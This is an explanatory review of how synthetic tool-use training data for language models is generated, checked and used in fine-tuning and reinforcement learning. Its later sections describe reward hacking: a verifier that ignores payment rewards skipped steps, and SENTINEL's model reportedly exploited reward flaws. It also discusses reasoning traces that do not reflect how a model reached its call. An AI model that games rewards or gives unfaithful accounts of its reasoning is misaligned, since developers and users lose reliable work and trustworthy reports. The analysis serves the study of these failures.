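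The amount of reasoning in the training data can also affect whether a student keeps using tools. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, a study from November, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images on three datasets. Each had 2,000 examples of similar total length, including 500 without tools. The others used a tool for enlarging part of an image or one for running code. The datasets differed in the number of calls per example, so those with more calls had less reasoning before each one. All three models then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers:

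| Calls per tool-using example | Reasoning tokens per call | Tool use before reinforcement learning | Tool use after | Accuracy after, with tools | Accuracy after, without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 2–3 | 302 | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% | 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The model that had seen the most calls almost stopped making them. A simple equation from the paper explains why. Let $I$ be the share of attempts that use a tool, $C$ the success rate of those attempts, and $D$ the success rate of the rest. In an idealized version of the training,

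$$\frac{dI}{dt}=I(1-I)(C-D).$$

Tool use grows only if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them. If half the attempts use a tool and succeed 40% of the time, while the others succeed 60%, the right-hand side is $0.25\times(-0.2)=-0.05$, and tool use declines.

Hu and colleagues suspect that the model that reasoned little before each call had learned to call tools at the wrong moments. To test this, they took the dataset with the most calls and kept the examples with the most reasoning per call, about a quarter of the original text. They repeated these examples so that the total amount of training stayed about the same. After reinforcement learning, the new model was more accurate than the original on all five benchmarks and also beat a model trained on a random selection.

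This is good evidence that examples with longer reasoning tend to be better, but not that the extra words themselves help, since those examples may differ in other ways. The benchmarks were also a poor test of tool use. None of the three models was noticeably more accurate with tools than without them, so giving up tools was a reasonable result of the training.

### Whether the reasoning has to be correct

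If a student learns from the content of a trace, errors in it should do damage. Li and colleagues tested this by altering their 4,618 mathematics solutions in various ways before training:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
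| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training on wrong details did the model little harm, but training on steps in a broken order harmed it badly. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. That claim has limits, because the model became useless when every digit in the training data was random. The solutions with wrong answers may also have contained mostly sound steps. The smaller differences are uncertain too. For example, the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers come mainly from three problems in the 30-problem AIME test.

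Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and gave each problem the reasoning for a different one. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using 500,000 examples. Each example contained the maze, a record of the steps that a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the path. In the swapped version, the record came from an unrelated maze. The table shows the share of test mazes solved by models trained on two types of maze:

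| Training data | Branching mazes | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct record and path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped record and path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on irrelevant records did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. Accuracy fell when only some of the records were swapped, then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore suggest that the records' consistency matters more than their meaning. They report similar results for an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text.

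These findings support two readings of what a trace does. On the first, the model writes down an intermediate conclusion and uses it later, so the content of the trace matters. Qi's results fit this reading, because a few words about the right tool nearly eliminated wrong choices. The damage from shuffled steps fits it too, since a step cannot build on one that has not appeared yet.

The other explanation is that the text helps for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and a regular format may make the answer easier to learn. The results from the swapped mazes are the best evidence for this, since their records contained no information about the problem.

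Both findings can be true because the tasks differ. A maze prompt contains everything needed to find the path, so a model can learn to ignore the reasoning trace. A long mathematical solution depends on results that appear only in the reasoning. Tool use includes steps of both kinds. When the assistant returns Mei Davis's bottle, it can copy the item number from the order record. When it compares the savings from two options, the sums may appear only in its reasoning, and an error there is likely to reach the customer. Correct reasoning therefore probably matters most for plans and calculations that the model cannot copy from a tool result. None of these studies tested this by training a tool-using model on corrupted traces.

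### Why a sound trace may not explain the call

Even a correct trace may not influence the call that follows it. When the model writes a call, it can draw on the schemas, the request and all the tool results, as well as its own reasoning. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting both the reasoning and the call, but does not require the call to depend on the reasoning. For example, if an order record already determines the item number, the model can learn to write a sensible explanation and a correct call independently.

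The maze experiments offer a rare chance to check this, because a program can test every step of the record. When models trained only on correct records of branching mazes found a correct path, the record was fully valid 87.9% of the time on problems about as hard as the training examples, and 51.8% of the time on the hardest problems. A single invalid step is enough to fail a record, so many of the invalid records may have been mostly right. Still, the models often found a correct path without correctly carrying out the procedure they appeared to follow.

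Reinforcement learning widened the gap in one case. The model trained on cave-like mazes went from solving 56.2% of them to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the solution, so the model was not penalized for an invalid record. Validity stayed around 98% for the branching mazes, so the decline is not inevitable.

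*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows why reading the text cannot settle whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or justified one it already had. The researchers trained two models on the same reasoning texts, so both learned to write the same words. To make one model reason after the fact, they put the correct answer in its prompt and asked for plausible reasoning. The other, an ordinary baseline, had to work the answer out. *Position* (2025) warns more generally against treating such text as a record of thought just because it resembles English.

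A more direct test is to edit the trace and see whether the call changes. A developer could change the item number in the trace and have the model write the call again. If the call still contains the original number, the model must have taken it from somewhere else, probably the order record. The developer has to test each part of the call separately, because the reasoning may determine which tool the model chooses but not the values it fills in.

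## Checking examples by format, execution and judgement

A developer can test a function call more strictly than the reasoning that precedes it. A program can check the call against its schema and then run it, and a model can compare the result with the request. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) combines these three checks in a pipeline. It used 3,539 web services from ToolBench that had answered a trial request, plus 134 Python functions. A teacher model received descriptions of some of these tools and a few examples, then wrote new requests and the calls to answer them.

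### One wrong call, three checks

In an example from the paper, the request is "What is the weather in Palo Alto?" The tool has a required parameter for the location and an optional one for the temperature unit. Suppose the teacher had written this call:

```json
{
  "name": "weather_api.get_current_weather",
  "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco", "units": "Celsius"}
}
```

The format check parses the JSON and confirms that the tool and its arguments exist in the schema. It would reject a call with a missing bracket, an invented tool or an argument called "city", which isn't in the schema. This call passes because "San Francisco" and "Palo Alto" are both valid text.

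The execution check runs the call and discards it if it ends in an error, such as a wrong type, a missing argument or a timeout. The weather service returns the temperature in San Francisco, so the call passes this check too. A successful run shows only that the tool accepted the call, and a correct call can still fail if a slow service times out.

For the semantic check, another language model receives the request, the available tools, the call and its result. It is instructed to reject the example if the arguments look wrong, the tool was a poor choice, there are more or fewer calls than the user wanted, or the result is irrelevant or contains an error. If the user asks about one city and the call names another, this judge should detect the mismatch, which no other check in the pipeline can do. But if a user in France asks for the temperature in Paris and the service returns the one for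 Paris, Texas, the call still repeats the user's own word. If the result is only a number, the judge has no evidence of a mistake.

Examples that pass all three checks join the pool of samples that the pipeline shows the teacher. If the judge misses an error, the teacher can therefore copy it into new examples.

### Losses at each stage

The team asked four teachers for 40,000 examples each:

| Teacher | Passed | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed judge | Pass rate |
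|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 33,659 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 84.15% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 26,384 | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 65.96% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 15,385 | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 38.46% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 13,769 | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 34.42% |

(The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B add up to only 39,000.)

Execution removed the most examples from the two weaker teachers. The judge received only examples that had passed the other checks, so its share of all removals understates its rejection rate. It rejected 32% of the DeepSeek-Coder examples that ran successfully, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V2-Chat. For Mixtral-8x22B, it removed slightly more examples than the other two checks combined. Many calls that run are therefore still wrong by the judge's assessment, especially when the teacher is weak. The team released about 60,000 examples, all from the two stronger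 teachers.

Liu, Hoang and colleagues tested whether the rejected examples were harmful by putting them back into the training data. Accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard fell when they added examples that had failed the judge, and also when they added examples that had failed execution. The student with 1.3 billion parameters lost more accuracy than the one with 7 billion. A shortage of data can't explain the drop, because the additions made the training set larger. Some of the rejected examples may still have been good, since the test measured only their effect as a group.

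### Rules and narrow questions

ToolACE, by Liu, Huang and colleagues, cannot run most of its calls because a model invented many of the tools, so it checks them with more detailed rules instead. These rules check that each schema is complete, that the called tool is on the list of available tools, and that all required parameters are present. Regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, test whether a value such as a date has the right form. Other rules cover the conversation. A tool result must follow a call to the same tool, the speakers must take turns in the right order, and replies must not be too long, break off or mix languages.

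None of these rules can tell whether a value is true or whether it came from the user. For such errors the pipeline turns to language models, but the team found that a model did poorly when it had to judge a whole example at once. It therefore split the task into narrower questions, each for a separate model:

- Does any argument contain a value that appears in neither the user's request nor the system's instructions?
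- Do the responses complete the task and respect the user's constraints?
- Does the simulated tool result match the tool's description?

The question about invented values is strict. APIGen's published version of the Palo Alto example would fail it, because the call asks for Celsius although the user mentioned no unit. One of ToolACE's own examples would probably fail too. The paper presents it as correct, but the assistant looks up news about the Lakers using the team number 13, which the user never gave.

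The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of its data and tested it on an earlier version of the Berkeley leaderboard:

| Test | No checks | Rules only | Rules and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls compared with accepted answers | 90.82 | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| Calls that the benchmark runs | 91.18 | 92.79 | 91.81 |
| Irrelevance detection | 82.92 | 90.00 | 89.17 |
| Overall | 89.59 | 90.47 | 91.41 |

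The two layers together added 1.8 points, even though each one made the dataset smaller. This gain is useful but small compared with the more than 14 points that training on unchecked examples had already added. The rules helped mostly with irrelevance detection. The evidence that the judges helped is weaker, because they improved only one of the three component scores and the other two fell by almost a point.

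### Comparing the final state

When a tool changes a database, a program can compare the final state with the intended one, as in τ-bench and APIGen-MT. *AgentSkiller* (2026) applies this test to trajectories on tool servers. A model writes a script to carry out a trajectory. Once the script works, the pipeline reuses it for trajectories with the same structure but different data, without calling the model again. A failed run does not always mean that the trajectory was wrong, so the pipeline also sorts failures into policy violations, invalid data and server bugs.

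A state check accepts any sequence of actions that produces the right result. If a user wants a file renamed and moved, the assistant may do either first. But the check can't verify the Palo Alto request, because looking up the weather changes nothing. It would also pass an assistant that processed Mei Davis's return correctly and then told her the wrong refund amount.

State checks also depend on the code behind the tools. *EigenData* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of cooperating models that builds, audits and repairs tool-use data. In a test on 200 multi-turn tasks from the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard, the system reported errors in 143. These included faulty tool code in 91 tasks, faulty reference solutions or scoring in 82, and faulty schemas in 39, with some overlap.

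Several of the code errors produce no error message, so an execution check would miss them. One tool returns the zip code "00000" for any city it doesn't recognize. Another tool's schema allows a car's headlights to be set to "on", "off" or "auto", but the code treats "auto" as "off". If a user says it is getting dark and the assistant chooses "auto", the headlights stay off and the state check marks a sensible call as wrong.

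These faults appear to have distorted the ranking of models. On the original multi-turn test, GLM-4.6 scored 68.00% and GPT-5.2 only 28.12%. Chen and colleagues then had people write new tasks in the repaired environments and judge the outcomes without a reference solution. GPT-5.2 passed 65.0% of these tasks and GLM-4.6 passed 54.8%. The repaired benchmark, which combines a state check, a check for essential calls and a model judge, ranked five models in the same order as the human judges, except that it had GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 tied. With only about 40 tasks per model, the human ranking is uncertain where scores are close. The experiment repaired a test, not a training set, so it doesn't measure how much a student model would gain from repaired data.

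### How many errors remain

The quality of checked data depends on the teacher as well as the check. Let $e$ be the share of examples that are faulty before the check, $c$ the share of faulty examples that the check catches, and $f$ the share of good examples that it wrongly rejects. The share of faulty examples among those it keeps is

$$\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 examples, 20% of which are faulty, and a check removes 80% of the faulty examples and 10% of the good ones. It removes 160 of the 200 faulty examples and 80 of the 800 good ones. Of the 760 examples left, 40 are faulty, or 5.3%.

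A check with these properties multiplies the ratio of faulty to good examples by $(1-c)/(1-f)$, or two ninths. If a weaker teacher gets 60% of its examples wrong, 25% of the examples that pass the same check are faulty. This is why Liu, Hoang and colleagues recommend stricter checks for weaker teachers.

APIGen reports a fault rate close to the 5.3% in the example. Three people inspected 600 released examples and found faults in 28, or 4.7%, mostly wrong values or unnecessary calls. The two teachers that generated the dataset had a combined pass rate of 75%, compared with 76% in the example. The fault rate and pass rate alone are not enough to work out $c$ and $f$. If every rejected example was faulty, the checks caught about 88% of the faulty examples and rejected no good ones. If only half were faulty, the checks caught about 78% and also rejected about 15% of the good examples. To tell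 these cases apart, people would have to inspect a sample of the rejected examples too.

Other pipelines have higher error rates after checking. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates data for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a model judged whether the final screen matched the task. People examined 100 of the trajectories it had accepted and agreed with 87 of its verdicts. Most of the 13 disagreements were minor, borderline cases, but with a sample this size the true rate of disagreement could be from about 8% to 21%.

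Developers sometimes compare two model judges instead, which is cheaper than paying people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data about which permissions an agent should give its helpers. A judge built on GLM-5.2 kept 2,871 trajectories, or 65%, and rejected 1,542. On a sample of 100 trajectories, its verdicts matched those of GPT-6 Sol 91% of the time. Two judges that each accepted 65% of examples at random would agree about 55% of the time, so chance clearly doesn't explain the match. But the agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were right, since two models can make the same mistakes.

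### Good examples that fail

A check is more likely to reject good examples when they are difficult or unusual, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a dataset begins with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and the teacher gets 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones wrong. The check catches 80% of the errors in both groups, but it also rejects 5% of the good easy examples and 20% of the good hard ones. After filtering, the share of hard tasks falls from 50% to 36%, and 20% of the remaining hard examples are faulty, compared with about 2% of the easy ones.

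Some of this bias comes from rules that work well for ordinary cases. ToolACE's rule against mixed languages catches garbled output, but it could also reject a correct reply that quotes a Spanish address to an English-speaking customer. *ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2026) argues that plain filtering favours short requests, simple schemas and users who spell everything out.

Another common reason to reject a task is that the teacher failed it. *CUA-Gym* (2026) builds tasks for agents that operate computers. A vote among model judges removed about 3,100 tasks, and a teacher then attempted each of the rest. *CUA-Gym* dropped another 1,278 because the teacher either failed every attempt or scored trivially on the first. Dropping the tasks a teacher fails removes impossible ones, but also possible ones that are too hard for that teacher. The loss was probably small here, as 32,112 tasks remained.

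An execution check also can't test examples where the right response contains no call because none of the available tools can answer the request. The APIGen team had to create such examples separately, by taking 8,000 checked examples, removing either a tool that the answer used or a parameter that it needed, and changing the answer to a refusal.

Omitting requests that no tool can answer can harm a model more than failing to filter out errors. Liu, Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 examples from APIGen's public dataset and, separately, on 25,000 from their own dataset, ToolACE, which includes such requests. The model trained on APIGen's examples scored 11.87% on irrelevance detection and 40.51% overall, compared with 86.42% and 58.19% for the model trained on ToolACE's. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the gap is far larger than the 1.8 points that ToolACE gained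 from its checks.

Filtering can still be worthwhile on hard tasks. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained models on command-line tasks, with and without the trajectories that had failed a verifier. On simpler tasks, removing the failures cut the data from 35,100 trajectories to 25,400 and left the score almost unchanged, at 56.4 compared with 56.0. On harder tasks, it cut the data from 7,100 to 3,500 and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. These scores have a reported spread of two to three points, so the improvement is uncertain, but discarding half of the hard data did no visible harm.

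### Repairing examples

A pipeline can keep more of the difficult examples if it corrects those that fail its checks. ToolLoop first chooses which functions the answer should use, then writes a matching request, then writes the complete calls. It checks each stage with rules and a model. When a check fails, the teacher receives its faulty output with an explanation of the specific error, such as an unmatched bracket in the arguments, and tries again up to three times. According to Zeng and colleagues, one or two retries fix most fixable errors.

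Training on 11,000 ToolLoop examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the Berkeley leaderboard's single-turn tasks from 82.14% to 86.40%. Training the same model on 60,000 APIGen examples instead raised it to 83.11%. Some of ToolLoop's tools came from the leaderboard, but removing them lowered the score only to 86.07%. The comparison with APIGen doesn't isolate the effect of the retries, because the two pipelines also choose tools and write requests differently.

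Retries give errors more chances to get through. Suppose the teacher cannot solve a task, so all of its attempts are wrong, and the check catches 80% of wrong attempts. A single attempt slips through 20% of the time. With one attempt and three retries, the chance that a wrong answer eventually passes is

$$1-0.8^4\approx 59\%,$$

if the check's misses are independent.

EigenData repairs finished conversations. A model marks the turns that contain an error, and the system keeps everything before the first of them. It then uses the live tools to regenerate the faulty turns and any later ones that may depend on them. If the call that returned Mei Davis's bottle had the wrong item number, the system would keep the look-up of her order and regenerate the call, its result and the final answer. The same method can update old data when a tool changes. If a developer renames a function from "cancel_reservation"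 to "cancel_booking", only conversations that use it need updating.

The system also has to repair code, which it checks with tests written by a model, so a failure may come from a faulty test. After a set number of failed corrections, a judge decides whether the test or the function is wrong, and the system rewrites that one. Without this step, the system could keep changing correct code until it passed a faulty test.

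GENESISFUNC combines automatic checks with human repair. It first applies rules similar to ToolACE's. GPT-4o then gives each conversation a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the pipeline accepts those above 0.75. People review the examples that fail either check and correct them where they can. In a dataset of 4,500 conversations, about 5% needed review, which took about 15 hours, or roughly four minutes per reviewed conversation.

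Reviewers spend their time on examples where the automatic checks found a problem, and they recover good examples that those checks would have discarded. But they don't look at errors that GPT-4o confidently accepted. Xu and colleagues put the error rate after the automatic checks below 5%, and trace more than 80% of those errors to parameter values, the same kind of mistake as the wrong city in the weather request.

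The effect on the student was small, about the same as that of ToolACE's judges. Compared with training on unchecked data, training on data that had gone through the whole process raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 92.68% to 93.31% on the leaderboard's expert-written functions and from 83.08% to 83.78% on the user-contributed ones. The first gain could be partly chance, given how much scores varied between training runs.

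## Building executable environments and training by reward

A developer can use a check to decide whether a finished example enters the dataset. If the tools run on real code, the same check can also score the student's own attempts during training, so the developer doesn't need finished examples. The student writes trajectories, a verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. For Mei Davis's return, the developer would supply the shop's database, the tools, her request and a test of the final order status, but no recorded calls or reasoning.

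*Agent World Model* (2026) has a model generate all of these parts. The model starts from a description of a scenario and a list of tasks, designs a database, and fills it with the records the tasks need. It then writes Python tools that read and change the database, and finally the code that checks each task. The student can reach the database only through the tools. EigenData, the system Chen and colleagues used to repair the Berkeley leaderboard, assigns the database and the code to separate agents. Its database agent adds rare cases, such as sold-out flights, so that training covers failures too.

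Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The student attempts the same task $G$ times, and attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$. In the version that *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes, the advantage of an attempt is

$$A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G).$$

Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 0.75, and each of the six failures has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the task.

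### The tasks behind DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-AI trained this model on more than 85,000 tasks of four kinds:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | From the internet |
| Problems that need code | 5,908 | Real | From the internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

The team advertises over 1,800 generated environments, but these serve only the general tasks, about 5% of the total.

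For the search tasks, the team sampled little-known subjects from web text. An agent explored each subject with a search engine and wrote a question and its answer. Several other agents, with different model versions and prompts, then tried to answer the question. A verification agent checked all the answers by searching, and the pipeline kept the question only if the first agent's answer was correct and every other answer was wrong, which removed easy questions.

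It also makes the quality of the final set depend heavily on the verification agent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong recorded answer, and the other agents all fail on 20% of the 900 sound ones. Those 180 questions remain, along with nearly all of the 100 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The faulty share rises from 10% to about 36% before the verification agent removes anything. If it catches 90% of the faulty questions, about 5% of the final set is still wrong.

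The software tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. DeepSeek-AI collected millions of reported problems with the code changes that resolved them, and used rules and model judges to select those with a clear description, a fix and tests. An agent then installed each program and ran its tests. DeepSeek-AI counted an environment as usable only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before.

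For general tool use, an agent builds the environment and the task together:

1. It receives a category, such as trip planning, and finds or generates data to store in a database.
2. It writes a set of tools as functions.
3. It proposes a simple task, with one function that solves it and another that verifies the result. The solution can call the tools and do calculations but can't read the database directly, so a working solution proves that the tools are sufficient. If the verifier rejects the solution, the agent revises either function until they agree.
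4. It makes the task harder in steps, updates both functions, and adds tools if the existing ones no longer suffice.

DeepSeek-V3.2 then attempted every task 100 times, and the team dropped those it never solved. A task with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of surviving this filter, compared with 8% if the model had only eight attempts. The gradual increase in difficulty guards against trivial tasks.

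In the published example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals may cost at most 350 yuan, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels come with looser rules. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can check one quickly. But the request gives the lower price ranges as 200–500 and 500–800 yuan, so a hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls under two different rules. A verifier that applies the stricter rule would reject a plan that the request allows.

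### Whether the practice carries over

The DeepSeek-AI team first tested whether the general tasks were hard enough to be useful, using a random sample of 50. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the earlier model used to generate the tasks, succeeded 12% of the time on a single attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. With four attempts per task, the figures were 26% and 82%. The tasks are clearly not trivial, though a verifier that rejects correct answers would also lower the scores.

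To test transfer, the team trained the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V3.2 with reinforcement learning on the general tasks alone, with its long reasoning switched off. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-Bench and on two benchmarks of MCP tools, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the training included none of these benchmarks' tools or environments. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning had covered only search and code, did no better on these benchmarks than the fine-tuned model had before this training.

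This is good evidence that practice in generated environments carries over to unfamiliar tools, but weaker evidence that the environments had to be generated, because the general tasks also cover a wider range of tools than search and programming. Real environments with the same range might have worked as well.

### What fine-tuning and reward each teach

Supervised fine-tuning provides a target for every token, so a few thousand trajectories can teach a student the format of a call and the usual order of steps. Reinforcement learning scores only the whole attempt, but it covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* also objects that fine-tuning data depends on particular versions of the tools, so the student generalizes poorly when the tools change.

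Developers usually fine-tune first because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. If the student solves a task with probability $p$, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8.$$

At a 1% success rate, this chance is about 8%, so most of the computation is wasted. If fine-tuning first raises the success rate to 20%, the chance rises to 83%.

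Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on the same base models. Their own method, COVERT, starts with simple, checked examples and makes them harder without changing the correct call. It may add similar but useless tools, make the request less direct or bury the result in a long system log. A program compares the student's call and answer with the reference. In other tasks the tool returns an error or the request lacks a required value, and a small model judges whether the student responded sensibly. The fine-tuned models had trained on Toucan's recorded trajectories. These are the overall scores, in percent, on the third version of the Berkeley leaderboard and on ACEBench:

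| Training | Berkeley, 7B model | ACEBench, 7B | Berkeley, 14B | ACEBench, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 42.6 | 56.5 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 57.0 | 41.8 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.2 | 51.2 | 59.9 | 59.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 59.1 | 53.9 | 62.1 | 61.8 |

Combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave the best results, and each method helped more with a different skill. In the 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the score on Berkeley's multi-turn tasks from 15.6% to 18.3%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 14.9%. Reinforcement learning helped more with irrelevance detection, raising the score from 69.3% to 81.2%, compared with 76.3% after fine-tuning.

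Much of this pattern probably comes from the data. Toucan contains long conversations, whereas COVERT's environments return fixed results and don't simulate lasting changes, so they offer little practice at long tasks. The comparison also favours reinforcement learning because it used the same system prompt in training as in the tests. Fine-tuning cut the score on ACEBench's category of unusual cases from 68.6% to 27.3%, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the prompt's format caused much of the drop.

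Fine-tuning also damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did. The larger model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 48.7% to 42.0% after fine-tuning but only to 48.2% after reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of text the student already writes, while fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's style.

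### Tasks built from the student's failures

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the student improves, because the student solves more of the tasks on every attempt. SENTINEL, by Wang and colleagues, therefore writes new tasks during training. After every 12 batches of attempts, a model called the controller reads a sample of failures and successes and lists the recurring errors. A proposer then writes up to ten tasks designed to provoke those errors, and the student trains on these along with the original tasks. For instance, if the student often picks the wrong version of a product, the proposer might write a request from a customer who has ordered two blue water bottles of different sizes.

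The errors changed during training. Early on, the student often left out a necessary action, such as calculating a price difference. Later it tended to choose the right action but carry it out without asking the customer to confirm.

The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and the retail tasks of τ²-bench. The reward combined the benchmark's own success check with deductions, such as 0.5 for changing an order without first verifying the customer's identity and 0.15 for each repetition of an identical call. A comparison model trained by reinforcement learning on tasks generated in advance. The table gives the chance, in percent, that one, two or three attempts at a task all succeed:

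| Training | Pass^1 | Pass^2 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Tasks generated in advance | 69.0 | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| SENTINEL | 74.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |

Fine-tuning on 2,872 trajectories, without reinforcement learning, brought the same model to 74.3%, almost as high as SENTINEL did. From there, reinforcement learning on the tasks generated in advance lowered the score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the general tasks led the fine-tuned model to repeat calls or exploit flaws in the reward. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning therefore does not always help, although it did with COVERT. The evidence comes from one small model in one domain, and the training and test shops had the same tools and policies but different customers and orders.

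A system that searches for failures may also find faulty tasks. In SENTINEL's published prompt, the new task keeps the actions recorded as correct for the task the student failed and changes only the customer's side. If those actions are wrong, a student that acts correctly fails. The controller may then treat the failure as a weakness, and the proposer would write more tasks with the same wrong answer.

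### Open-weight models in 2026

For Kimi K2 in 2025, Kimi Team combined simulated conversations with reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. Reports on models released in 2026 describe similar training across more kinds of work. For *GLM-5* (2026), a model expanded real programming and command-line work into new task ideas. An agent turned each idea into a description, an isolated software environment and test scripts, producing thousands of environments. *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) extends the approach to professional work with files and office software. One agent plans the contents of a workspace, a repair step fixes inconsistencies, and another agent then writes the tasks. A fine-tuned version of the same model grades the attempts.

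Several developers train a separate specialist for each kind of task and then combine them. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the specialists wrote training data for the final model. Training on this data left the model slightly behind the specialists, and reinforcement learning then closed the gap. The successor in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) use on-policy distillation instead. Each specialist goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The final model $\pi_\theta$ writes its own trajectories, and training moves its predictions towards those of the specialists $\pi_{E_i}$. DeepSeek-V4 minimizes

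$$\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of predictions differ and $w_i$ is the weight of specialist $i$. The student has a target at every token, as in fine-tuning, but in situations that it reached itself.

*K2-Horizon* (November 2026) describes a different order of training stages. Its largest model is made by merging the specialists' parameters and then fine-tuning again at the end.

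Running so many environments is itself a technical problem. DeepSeek-V4's system can run hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once, and other jobs may interrupt a training run at any time. Restarting unfinished attempts would bias the training, because short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the student would learn to write less. The system instead saves every token and resumes from the last one. It also replays the stored results of earlier commands, so that an action such as a payment doesn't happen twice. *Kimi K3* (2026), a July report on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also describes saved environments for very long tasks.

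When tools are in use, DeepSeek-V4 keeps all earlier reasoning even after the user sends a new message, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 deleted it.

The newest models score much higher than their predecessors, but comparing finished models doesn't show how much the environments contributed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, reports that the score on the programming benchmark Deep-SWE rose from 54.4% to 74.2%, slightly above the 73.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

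### When the verifier accepts a wrong result

Suppose a generated environment asks the student to book a hotel room and charge the customer's card. Booking and payment are separate tools that write to separate tables, and a model has written this verifier:

```python
def verify(db):
    booking = db.find("bookings", guest="Mei Davis", hotel="Lakeside")
    return booking is not None and booking.status == "confirmed"
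```

The function does not check the payment. If three of eight attempts book and pay, two only book, and three fail to book, five attempts receive a reward of 1. The average is 0.625, so the two unpaid bookings have the same advantage as the three correct ones, +0.375. If the verifier also checked the payment, the unpaid bookings would have an advantage of −0.375.

In a fixed dataset, this flaw would let in a fixed number of bad examples. In reinforcement learning, the number can grow. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that skip the payment, $C$ their pass rate, and $D$ the pass rate of the other attempts. The idealized equation that Hu and colleagues used for the decline of tool calls applies here too, and its solution is

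$$\frac{s(t)}{1-s(t)}=\frac{s(0)}{1-s(0)}\,e^{(C-D)t}.$$

Suppose attempts that skip the payment pass 95% of the time, because they leave out a step that can fail, and the others pass 80% of the time. If 5% of attempts skip the payment at the start, half do so at $t\approx 20$ and 95% at $t\approx 39$. A length penalty, such as the one in DeepSeek-V3.2's reward, would speed this up because attempts that skip the payment are shorter. Learned cheating can also spread to a model's behaviour on other tasks.

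Many checks on generated environments would miss this flaw because they test only whether the verifier accepts correct work. Each of DeepSeek-V3.2's general tasks must have a solution that the verifier accepts, and *Envs-FORGE* (2026) keeps an environment only if its reference solution earns the full reward. The hotel verifier would pass both checks, since a solution that books and pays leaves a confirmed booking. The software repair tasks have a better safeguard, because at least one test must fail on the unrepaired code.

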